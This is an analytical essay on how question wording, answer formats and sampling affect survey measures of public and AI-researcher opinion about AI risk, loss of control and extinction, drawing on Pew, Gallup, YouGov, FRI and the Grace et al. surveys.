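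In the factory story, participants trusted the system significantly less than the manager under four of the names, but not when it was called a "robot" or a "computer program". Langer and colleagues say that researchers using different terms could therefore reach opposite conclusions. This slightly overstates the contrast, because a significant result for one term and a non-significant one for another doesn't show that the two terms differ. Both experiments also predate the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. To someone who now uses a chatbot every day, "AI" may sound more familiar or more alarming than it did then.

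Their finding about control bears on a well-known trend in American opinion of AI. In Pew's 2021 survey, people who were more concerned than excited outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one, but Pew had also changed its wording. Roser notes that in 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", after explaining that these learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. In 2026 it asked about "artificial intelligence (AI)".

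If "computer programs" made AI sound more controllable, or if the harmless examples put people at ease, some of the apparent rise in concern came from the new wording, though it is unknown how much. Pew could find out by giving the 2021 wording to a random half of today's panel, which would also show whether "computer programs" still reassures people. Answers barely changed between 2025 and 2026, when the concerned share went from 50% to 52% and the excited share from 10% to 9%.

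### Descriptions that make AI sound human

Critics often argue that journalists mislead the public by writing that AI "thinks" or "decides". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such language makes people more afraid of losing control of AI. The analysis included 815 Americans without a background in computing, who answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles.

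The researchers randomly assigned each participant a topic and a wording. The articles were about either large language models, the systems behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. Each set of articles had two versions with the same content. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". This comes close to a strict test of framing. The questions covered thirteen outcomes, including agreement with statements about losing control of AI.

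The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, including loss of control. It was inconclusive on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

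For texts about language models alone, the result on loss of control was also inconclusive. These are the systems people are most likely to have in mind when they worry about takeover, so the experiment does not rule out an effect where it would matter most. The researchers also excluded people who did badly on a reading test after they had read the texts, which can make randomly assigned groups differ. In the language-model groups, they dropped 38 of the 200 people who read the plain version and 25 of the 200 who read the human-like one.

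The remaining 97 of the 815 participants read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The evidence that their view of society changed was very strong, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. The result on loss of control was inconclusive even in this group. The researchers used different statements about control before and after the reading, always in the same order, so a small change could occur just because the second set was easier or harder to agree with. The statements about safety testing had the same problem, so the change there is weaker evidence than the change on society.

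Langer and colleagues found that changing one noun affected ratings of controllability, while Hou and colleagues found that changing a whole style of writing had little effect. This may be because Langer's participants had only the noun to go on, while Hou's had several pages about how the systems work. If so, wording should matter most in short poll questions about unfamiliar subjects, which is how most pollsters ask about takeover. Neither study tested this explanation. Human-like descriptions could also have more effect over years of repeated exposure than they did in one sitting.

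### Percentages and "1 in X"

People who think extinction from AI is very unlikely may have no good way of putting that as a percentage. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), gives an example. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 2%, compared with 5% for extinction from any cause.

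FRI then asked the same people again and gave them a list of rare events with their actual probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. This time they answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction from AI fell from 2%, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a drop by a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million.

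This was not a randomised experiment. The same people answered twice, and their answers may have changed because they had had time to think, though a drop this large is hard to explain by that alone. FRI also changed two things at once, adding the examples and replacing the percentage with "1 in X". The sample was also unusual. According to Forecasting Research Institute and Williams, it consisted of college graduates, largely from the United Kingdom and the United States.

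The examples may have taught people what small numbers mean, or they may have hinted at the kind of number the researchers expected. Karger gives evidence for the second explanation. When FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest number that remained. They may have been copying, or they may have meant only that extinction was less likely than anything else on the list. Either way, their answer depended on where FRI ended its list.

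An exchange in the same interview supports the first explanation. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that a given American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. When he mentioned the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the correct answer, which he said was about 1 in 50,000. This is one person answering one question, but it shows that a comparison doesn't always lower people's estimates.

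Even experienced public figures can use percentages loosely. Karger recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15%. Many people would call a 15% chance of everybody dying an emergency, so her description and her number, heard separately, would give opposite ideas of what she believed.

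Each format has known faults. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Forecasting Research Institute and Morris, 2023) notes that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but overestimate their likelihood when asked to think about them, as they are in a survey question about extinction. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people misread "1 in X" because a larger X looks like a larger risk, so some take 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. It advises giving a number in more than one form.

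The same survey answers can also produce very different headline figures, depending on which average is reported. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, a study of how Americans saw a public warning from the Center for AI Safety, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI was about 15%. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would have chosen exactly zero.

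### Fixing the date or fixing the probability

A pollster can ask how likely something is by 2100, or by what year it will become 50% likely. Someone with complete and consistent beliefs would give compatible answers to both questions. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked when an AI system will have experiences of its own, such as feeling pain, and gave each respondent one of the two formats (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). That is a different matter from takeover, but just as hard for the public to date.

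The survey of 825 US adults asked some for the chance that such a system would exist by given dates. Their median answers were 5% that one already existed, 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. Others were asked when the chance would reach given levels, and their median answers were 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. The two sets of medians look very different for the later years, with a 60% chance by 2100 in the first and a 90% chance by 2075 in the second.

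Much of this may be because people who got fixed probabilities couldn't answer "never". The public's median probability that AI will never have such experiences was 25%. Anyone who puts that probability above 10% believes the chance will never reach 90%, so they can't truthfully say when it will. At least half of the public was in that position, and if they had to give a year anyway, the median year can't be a good guide to what they believed.

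Dreksler and colleagues also fitted a probability curve to each person's answers, which makes the two formats easier to compare. In an analysis that included 582 AI researchers as well as the public, they found no significant difference in median forecasts between the formats. This is reassuring about the medians, but less so about forecasts for later years, where the lack of a "never" option causes the most trouble. Pollsters would do better to ask whether people expect a takeover before asking when they expect it.

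### The same words with different respondents

A result can change just as much when the wording stays the same. In December 2023, an opt-in survey found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* identifies it as a YouGov poll for The Economist. Pew repeated the statement in January 2024 with the same wording and format in a probability sample of 5,140 adults, and 3% of those under 30 agreed. The opt-in poll also found that 48% of young adults opposed legal abortion, compared with 23% in Pew's survey.

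Pew also had doubts about the wording, since "is a myth" is ambiguous and the agree-or-disagree format encourages people to agree. But both surveys had these faults, so they can't explain the gap. Pew blames the same bogus respondents who say yes to nearly anything, some of whom may lie about their age to qualify for a reward. In an earlier test, 12% of opt-in respondents who gave their age as under 30 claimed to have a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic. The true share of Americans with such a licence rounds to zero.

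People who carelessly answer yes distort estimates of rare beliefs much more than estimates of common ones. If 10% of a sample say yes to everything, a belief that 50% of genuine respondents hold will appear to have 55% support, a small error, but one that 5% hold will appear to have 14.5%, almost three times the true figure. In an opt-in poll, a finding that half of people worry about AI is therefore fairly safe from this problem, while a finding that one in eight agrees that AI has already taken over could be mostly careless answers.

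Opt-in samples can still be useful for wording experiments. Langer, Hou and their colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. Each person saw a randomly chosen version, so the comparison between versions is fair for those participants. We can learn little about the public from their average answers, and the effect of the wording might also differ in people who never sign up for studies. Careless participants would usually make the effect look smaller, because someone who doesn't read the question can't react to its wording. For this reason, Langer's group excluded people who couldn't remember which term they had seen.

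Reader polls have a more basic problem than careless clicking, which is that they include only those readers of a publication who choose to respond. *Epoch Survey Reveals Growing Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (Pointer, 2026) reports a poll of readers of The Epoch Times, a conservative US newspaper. The newspaper collected 1,063 responses by email and social media over two days in May 2026. Of the respondents, 69% disagreed that humans will be able to keep control of increasingly advanced AI, about 11% believed humans could, and the other 20% were unsure or neutral. 76% agreed that advanced AI will develop objectives that humans did not explicitly specify, which is close to the agent view.

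Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states, can't explain the 69%, because the worried answer to that question was to disagree. It might have inflated the 76%. The sample is also a problem, because only Epoch Times readers could have received the invitation, and those who cared enough about AI to respond were probably more worried than the rest. Collecting more responses in the same way would not help, since they would come from the same kind of people. The poll shows what some of the newspaper's readers think, but it can't be used to estimate how many Americans share their view.

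### Which results hold up

The finding that more Americans see AI negatively than positively is the most reliable result so far. It holds whether or not the question offers a middle option, and whether it asks about feelings or predictions. It also doesn't depend on pollsters supplying the negative words. When Slingshot Strategies asked people an open question and recorded their spoken answers, many saw AI's potential, but concern was still widespread.

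The share of people who are positive about AI is much less certain, ranging from 9% to 34% even among good probability samples, depending on the question and the answer options. The share who fear a takeover is no more stable, since different groups of people agree depending on whether the question says "could", "may", "will" or "likely". A figure for any of these groups is meaningful only with the question printed beside it.

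Changes over time are easier to trust when the pollster has kept the wording fixed. Quinnipiac did so when it found that more people expected harm in March 2026 than a year earlier. Pew's wording was not quite the same throughout the rise it has recorded since 2021, but a few changed words seem unlikely to explain such a large change in the balance of opinion on their own.

The public's numerical estimates of extinction risk should not be read as measures of how likely people think extinction is, because the same people can answer 2% in one format and 1 in 30 million in another. The relative risk they assigned to AI changed much less. They put the chance of extinction from AI at two-fifths of the chance from any cause when answering in percentages, and at half when answering in the "1 in X" format. People seem to have had a fairly steady idea of how AI compares with other dangers while hardly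 knowing what number to give it.

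## Can people fear a takeover and still see AI as a tool?

Taken strictly, the tool view rules out a takeover, and the experts in Field's survey tended to hold either that view or the agent view. Most of the public probably believes something looser, for example that today's chatbots are useful tools but later systems may escape control. Pollsters often make people choose between a reassuring and an alarming statement about AI, but many people choose both when researchers let them.

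### What a forced choice hides

In 2025 Gallup asked US adults to choose between two statements: that AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which humans will learn to use to improve their lives, or that it is "very different" from what came before and "threatens to harm humans and society". Each statement got 49%. BetaNews reported the result under the headline *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't*.

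The same result could come from a country where most people agree with both statements. Suppose 19% believe only the reassuring one, 19% believe only the alarming one, 60% believe both and choose between them roughly at random, and 2% don't answer. Each statement then gets 19% + 30% = 49%. A forced-choice question can't distinguish that country from one where nobody believes both.

Each of Gallup's statements also combines a claim about how new AI is with a claim about what it will do. Someone who thinks AI is one more powerful technology, like the car, and will kill a lot of people agrees with half of each statement. So does someone who thinks AI is unlike anything before it and will cure most diseases.

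A year later, Gallup offered a middle option in a survey with Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 39% said more harm and 9% said more good. This was a different question, so the change from 49% to 39% doesn't mean fewer people feel threatened. But since about half chose "equal" when they could, many people who had to take a side in 2025 probably had mixed views too.

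Gallup also found that 71% of people who used generative AI every day chose the reassuring statement in 2025, compared with 35% of those who never used it. The firm suggested that acceptance may grow as more people use AI. But feeling threatened could equally lead people to avoid AI, and 64% planned to avoid it for as long as possible.

National figures since then don't support Gallup's suggestion. The share of Americans who said they had never used AI tools fell from 33% in April 2025 to 27% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University (2026), and the share using them to research topics rose from 37% to 51%. Over the same months, the share expecting more harm than good in daily life rose 11 points. Use and worry can evidently grow together, though bad news may have outweighed any reassurance people got from using AI.

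In the summer 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, people who used AI many times a month or almost every day were evenly split on its effect on the country, with 29% positive and 29% negative. Among non-users, 9% were positive and 54% negative. Yet heavy users were about as likely as non-users to expect AI to harm privacy (69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users) and jobs (57% and 58%). In an older YouGov poll, frequent users were more concerned than people who never used AI that it could end the human race. Using AI as a tool seems to help people see more of its benefits without removing their fears.

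In September 2026, Quinnipiac University asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans using AI worried 52% more, and autonomous agents worried 33% more. Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. We would expect people who see AI as a tool to worry more about its human users. But people who were very worried about both still had to pick one.

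In the same poll, 73% were concerned about human survival but only 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40% of Americans were concerned about survival without choosing agents. Some of them may fear that people will use AI to wipe out humanity, for instance by designing a virus. Others may expect a takeover but think that misuse will come sooner. The 33% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people fear a takeover. It could be too low because it leaves out this second group, or too high because some who chose agents may be worried about much lesser harms.

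The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that majorities considered the benefits of advanced AI a good reason to develop it, and that majorities also considered the risks a good reason not to. Two majorities of the same sample must overlap, so at least some people accepted both arguments. The institute wants limits on AI, so it would have little reason to exaggerate the appeal of the benefits.

### When people call opposite predictions likely

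In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 US adults how likely each of five predictions was to come true "at some point in the future".

| Prediction | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Total likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 39% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 42% | 64% |
| AI will help solve problems such as cancer and climate change | 15% | 45% | 60% |
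| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 38% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 34% | 53% |

At least 23% of the sample thought AI was likely both to help solve problems such as cancer and to escape human control, because the shares holding each belief (60% and 63%) add up to 23 points more than 100%. The two beliefs are compatible, and holding both is close to seeing AI as useful while fearing a takeover.

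At least 14% thought it likely both that AI will never surpass human intelligence and that it will destroy humanity. These predictions don't strictly contradict each other, since a virus can kill millions without any intelligence, and people could use a fairly stupid AI to start a war. The first and fourth predictions in the table are harder to reconcile. At least 24% thought AI was likely both to stay below human intelligence and to become too intellectually advanced for humans to control.

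Acquiescence could explain some of this. All five predictions, hopeful and grim, got between 53% and 64%, as we would expect if many people were calling every prediction likely.

Uncertainty is another possible explanation, because the question had no "not sure" option. The two questions just before it had one, which 17% and 13% chose. If 15% of the sample had no idea and picked "somewhat likely" every time, the remaining 85% would include 46% of the full sample who called "never surpass" likely and 38% who called "destroy humanity" likely. Those shares total 84%, so the two groups need not overlap. For "never surpass" and "too advanced to control", the shares would be 46% and 48%, which total 94%, so at least 9% of the full sample would still have called both likely. Uncertainty of this size could explain all of the smaller overlap but not all of the larger one.

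People may also use "likely" loosely. If it means a chance above 50%, nobody can consistently apply it to two outcomes that exclude each other. But suppose a woman puts the chance that AI never surpasses human intelligence at 45%. If it does surpass us, she thinks there is a 60% chance that we lose control. Her overall probability of losing control is

0.55 × 60% = 33%

She could call both 45% and 33% "somewhat likely", meaning that she takes the possibility seriously, and her beliefs would be perfectly consistent.

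For every prediction, many more people answered "somewhat likely" than "very likely", which fits especially well with the idea that they used "likely" loosely. But unsure people would probably choose the milder answer too, so the published totals aren't enough to tell the explanations apart. YouGov could learn more from the individual answers by checking whether the people who contradicted themselves had called all five predictions likely. Until someone does this, the 53% is a poor measure of how many Americans expect AI to destroy humanity. Half a year later, The Argument's poll of voters found about half as many who thought extinction likely.

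### Measuring hopes and fears separately

Psychologists try to avoid the weaknesses of single questions by using attitude scales, which combine people's ratings of a set of statements into a score. In *Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway describe how they built one of the most widely used scales for AI.

The researchers used themes from earlier research to write 16 positive and 16 negative statements about AI. In May 2019 they recruited 100 people living in the United Kingdom, nearly all of them in work, to rate each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They dropped one man who failed all eleven attention checks. Of the remaining 99 participants, 44 agreed with the negative statement "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people", 36 disagreed and 19 were neutral.

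In the same questionnaire, 86 of the 99 agreed that AI has many beneficial applications. At least 31 people thought both that AI has many benefits and that it might take control of people (86 + 44 − 99). Only 14 instinctively disliked AI, so at least 30 of the 44 who thought it might take control did not. The sample was small and far from representative, and agreeing that something "might" happen is a weak claim, but these participants did not treat usefulness and danger as opposites.

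Schepman and Rodway then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that people answer in similar ways. They first reversed the scores on the negative statements, so that a high score always meant a favourable view. The analysis produced two factors, one for the positive statements and one for the negative. If attitudes to AI ran along a single line from love to hate, one factor would have accounted for both, because enthusiasts would have rejected the negative statements about as firmly as they accepted the positive ones. After removing statements that fitted poorly, the researchers kept twelve positive and eight negative ones.

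The two factors correlated at 0.59, so people who saw more benefits tended to have fewer worries. But the two attitudes shared only about a third of their variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35). Schepman and Rodway therefore advise against averaging all twenty statements into one score. Someone who agrees strongly with everything and someone who is neutral about everything would both get a middling average, even though the first has strong mixed feelings and the second has hardly any feelings either way.

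The factors separate partly because the positive statements are mostly about what AI is good for, while the negative ones are mostly about what could go wrong. For example, a nurse can think AI reads scans well and still worry about who sees the patient's data.

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, could also create two factors artificially. People who agree with both the favourable and the unfavourable statements make the two groups look less opposed than they are. The scale can't rule this out because all its statements about benefits are favourable and all those about dangers unfavourable.

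Later studies have found the same two factors in larger samples. Schepman and Rodway confirmed them in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (2022) and again in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2026), which used ten statements and a representative sample of 500 people in the United Kingdom. *Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI)*, a study of 604 Americans that started from 96 other statements, also produced separate positive and negative scores. The pattern is clearly not a chance result from a sample of 99 British workers, but repeating it doesn't rule out acquiescence.

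### What Cronbach's alpha can and can't prove

Researchers usually report how well the statements in a scale hang together using Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k−1) × (1 − Σσᵢ²/σₜ²)

Here k is the number of statements, σᵢ² is the variance of the answers to one statement (a measure of how widely they spread), and σₜ² is the variance of people's total scores. If answers to the different statements are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the separate variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one statement also score high on the others, the totals spread out more and alpha gets closer to 1.

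We can work this out for the eight negative statements of 2019. Their separate variances add up to 9.84, and the variance of the total is 36. Alpha is therefore

8/7 × (1 − 9.84/36) = 0.83

which is what Schepman and Rodway reported, and researchers generally consider it good.

A scale can have a high alpha without measuring a single attitude. For example, *Mechanisms of nurses’ AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* used all twenty statements and reported an alpha of 0.952 for the positive ones, 0.955 for the negative ones and 0.903 overall.

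Suppose every statement has a variance of 1. By the formula, the total of the twelve positive statements must then have a variance of about 94.2 to give an alpha of 0.952, and the total of the eight negative ones a variance of about 48.7. If the nurses' hopes and fears were completely unrelated, the variance of the overall total would be the sum of these, 142.9, and the overall alpha would be

20/19 × (1 − 20/142.9) = 0.905

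That is almost exactly the published figure. The calculation is rough, because the real statements won't all have had the same variance. But it suggests that how useful a nurse found AI was a very poor predictor of how much she feared it, even though the overall alpha was above 0.9.

A high alpha also doesn't prove that a scale measures fear of takeover. The negative factor accounts for only about 22% of the variation in answers to the statement about AI taking control of people. The other 78% is specific to that statement or due to chance. Someone could get a high negative score from worries about spying, errors and unethical companies without believing in a takeover.

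Other scales measure only negative attitudes. The Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale, which Nomura and colleagues published in 2006, has 14 statements about robots. After other researchers reworded it for AI, a factor analysis separated negative attitudes to concrete uses of AI from negative attitudes to hypothetical uses, with a third factor for emotions and relationships. This separation is consistent with people being comfortable with today's products but afraid of what may come later.

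The Threats of Artificial Intelligence scale (Kieslich et al., 2021) measures how threatening people find specific functions of AI, such as making predictions or decisions, in a given field, such as medicine. It is better for finding out which uses frighten people than for measuring fear of takeover. Neither scale can show whether a frightened person also finds AI useful, because neither includes questions about benefits.

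### What people compare AI to

Researchers can avoid suggesting hopes or fears to people by asking them to describe AI in their own words. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 1,000 Americans in each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" They removed answers that looked like ChatGPT's, which left 11,790 metaphors, and sorted most of these into 20 groups using software and their own judgement.

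People most often compared AI to a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10%), or to a brain (10%), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Only 1% compared it to a god and 0.5% to a thief. About 31% of the answers were things that people simply use, if we count tools, search engines, computers and libraries. Some of the other answers combine usefulness with danger. One person described AI as a tame wolf, and another chose a genie because it can create both good and bad things.

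Over the period, people compared AI less often to a computer or search engine and more often to a teacher, friend or assistant. Their metaphors also became 41% warmer by the researchers' measure. If people could not fear AI while seeing it as a tool, we might expect this shift towards human-like comparisons to have made the metaphors colder. The warmth measure is based on a language model's associations between words, so it is only indirect evidence of how people felt.

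The study is also limited as evidence about takeover fears because its question was about how AI works, and someone who thinks AI works like a calculator may still fear where it will lead. Each person gave only one metaphor, so the study has some of the weakness of a forced choice. Participants came from the recruitment website Prolific, and all of them answered before AI agents were in wide use.

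In spring 2026, Slingshot Strategies let people speak for as long as they liked, which leaves more room for mixed feelings. The largest group, 33%, were "concerned but mixed". A 52-year-old man from Ohio called AI "scary and intriguing at the same time". He was using it more and more at work and for entertainment, and thought it could be very dangerous in the wrong hands.

### Why so few worried voters put AI first

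In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought AI likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. According to Jain, 25% thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and included AI. That is about 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely (2/27), compared with about 5% of the other voters (4/73). Because these figures are rounded, the gap could easily be zero, so expecting extinction seems to make little or no difference to whether voters put AI among their top issues.

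The simplest explanation is that a limit of two issues leaves little room for AI. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in October. A voter who is struggling with rent and has a son in the army might pick the economy and the war, however worried she is about AI. Gizmodo describes a 2026 poll with a much longer list, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other. AI's low rank in that poll suggests that the limit of two isn't the whole explanation.

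Some of the 27% may not believe extinction is likely. They may have chosen that answer because it was offered, or to express a general dislike of AI, and so have no reason to vote on it. This would explain why the answer was so weakly related to people's priorities. But people who do believe extinction is likely might also leave AI out of their priorities, if they expect it to happen long after they die or see no difference between the parties on the subject.

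It is less plausible that voters think the government is powerless. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 86% of Americans supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. People can support such a rule without basing their vote on it.

Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives. Someone who uses AI mainly to write emails experiences it as a tool every day and only reads about the threat. In The Argument's poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

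Opinion on data centres, which house the computers behind AI, also supports their argument. Between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring and summer surveys in 2026, opposition to building them locally rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to be bad for the country hardly changed. People seem to have reacted to the prospect of a data centre near their homes without becoming more pessimistic about AI in general.

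Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to make AI a leading issue. The attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from AI companies don't seem to have been enough. Just before the November elections, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs were still well ahead of AI.

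## What do AI researchers expect?

Wording affects how AI researchers, like the public, answer survey questions and how people later interpret the answers. For example, in a 2016 dispute, Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, was responding to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines much smarter than people. On Etzioni's behalf, the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, asked 193 of its fellows when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence". According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% expected it in more than 25 years, and 25% said never.

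Etzioni reported these results under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", although he hadn't asked the fellows about any threat. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and one of the fellows, objected. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Dafoe wrote that he had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried all the same. They added that the headline could equally have said that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. That would also have overstated the results, since people can expect something without thinking it inevitable.

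Bostrom had cited a survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers that did include a question about consequences. According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The two surveys don't conflict, because a researcher can expect superintelligence in 50 years and still fear it. In his reply, Etzioni defended the value of collecting data but didn't explain how a question about when superintelligence will arrive could measure fear of it.

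### The survey of 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked researchers about the danger directly in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they invited everyone they could reach who had published in one of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, offering $50 for taking part. They received responses from 2,778 people, or 15% of those with working addresses.

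Each participant got one of three similar questions about extinction, chosen at random, and a broader question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The shares in the last column come from the peer-reviewed version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025).

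| What is the probability that... | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| human inability to control advanced AI causes it? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| high-level machine intelligence, once it exists, has an "extremely bad" impact, such as human extinction? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

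The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. The question about control comes closest to AI takeover, since the others also cover people using AI to kill everyone.

The answers to that question are odd. Losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability in the table can't consistently be higher than the first. Yet its mean is 3.2 points higher. The standard deviations were 23 and 26 points, so the standard error of the difference is

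√(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) ≈ 1.2

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 5.5 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Reading about loss of control may have reminded people of a danger they would otherwise have overlooked. Some may also have misread the question as asking how likely disaster would be *if* humans couldn't control AI.

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean from 16.2 to 14.4, a difference within the margin of error of about 2.1 points. If we take the means at face value, researchers placed roughly nine-tenths of the danger in the next century, but they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

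Like many members of the public, many AI researchers had both hopes and fears about AI. Grace and colleagues found that 68% of the researchers they surveyed thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Takeover was also far from the researchers' main worry. They rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% thought AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A scenario in which AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and reduce humans' role in decisions came tenth in the published ranking. Even so, for every scenario, more than 30% of the researchers thought it deserved at least substantial concern.

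Researchers were least sure that AI would seek power. When asked what at least some leading AI systems would be like in 2043, 82% thought it likely or very likely that they would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only one of eleven traits for which the median answer was below an even chance. Seeking power is central to the agent view, so many researchers seem to have expected AI to be resourceful without expecting it to try to take control.

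Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines that followed the survey, all versions of the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. In *FAQ*, a later defence of the survey, Grace acknowledges that the 5% covers more than extinction and that some participants mentioned other outcomes in their comments.

The median probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 she still described the results as "coming soon".

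### Two dates for almost the same event

The same survey produced two very different dates for machines outdoing people at everything. The combined forecast of 1,714 participants gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Grace and colleagues asked another 774 participants about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. This group's combined forecast did not reach 50% until 2116.

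The date for occupations was 69 years later than the date for tasks. It should be no later, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too. In 2022 the gap was even larger, at 104 years, with 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations.

Nobody knows why participants gave later dates for automating all jobs than for automating all tasks. Before answering the question about jobs, they considered four occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and then named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's work may make automation seem harder than thinking about "tasks" in general. Also, only the question about tasks told participants to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some may also have estimated when employers would actually replace workers, although both questions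 asked only when automation would be feasible.

The answer format also affected the forecasts. Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 34 years when the question set the dates and asked for probabilities, but within 17 years when it set the probabilities and asked for dates.

These effects are larger than the change between 2022 and 2023 that attracted attention at the time, a 13-year drop in the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence. That change is still meaningful because the questions were the same in both years, but the forecast dates are much less reliable.

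### The expert panel of 2025–26

The best source for more recent views is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys repeatedly. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers from 19 May to 10 June 2026. For each of two scenarios, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best humans across mental and physical tasks.

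| Median expert forecast of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. The experts thought fast progress was dangerous partly because governments and society would have less time to adapt.

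The 2% and 10% refer to different outcomes from the 5% in the 2023 survey, though the figures look similar. For the panel, a takeover in which few people die wouldn't count as a catastrophe, but a war that AI starts by accident and that kills a billion people would, even if humans remained in charge. An expert's overall forecast also depends on how likely they think each scenario is.

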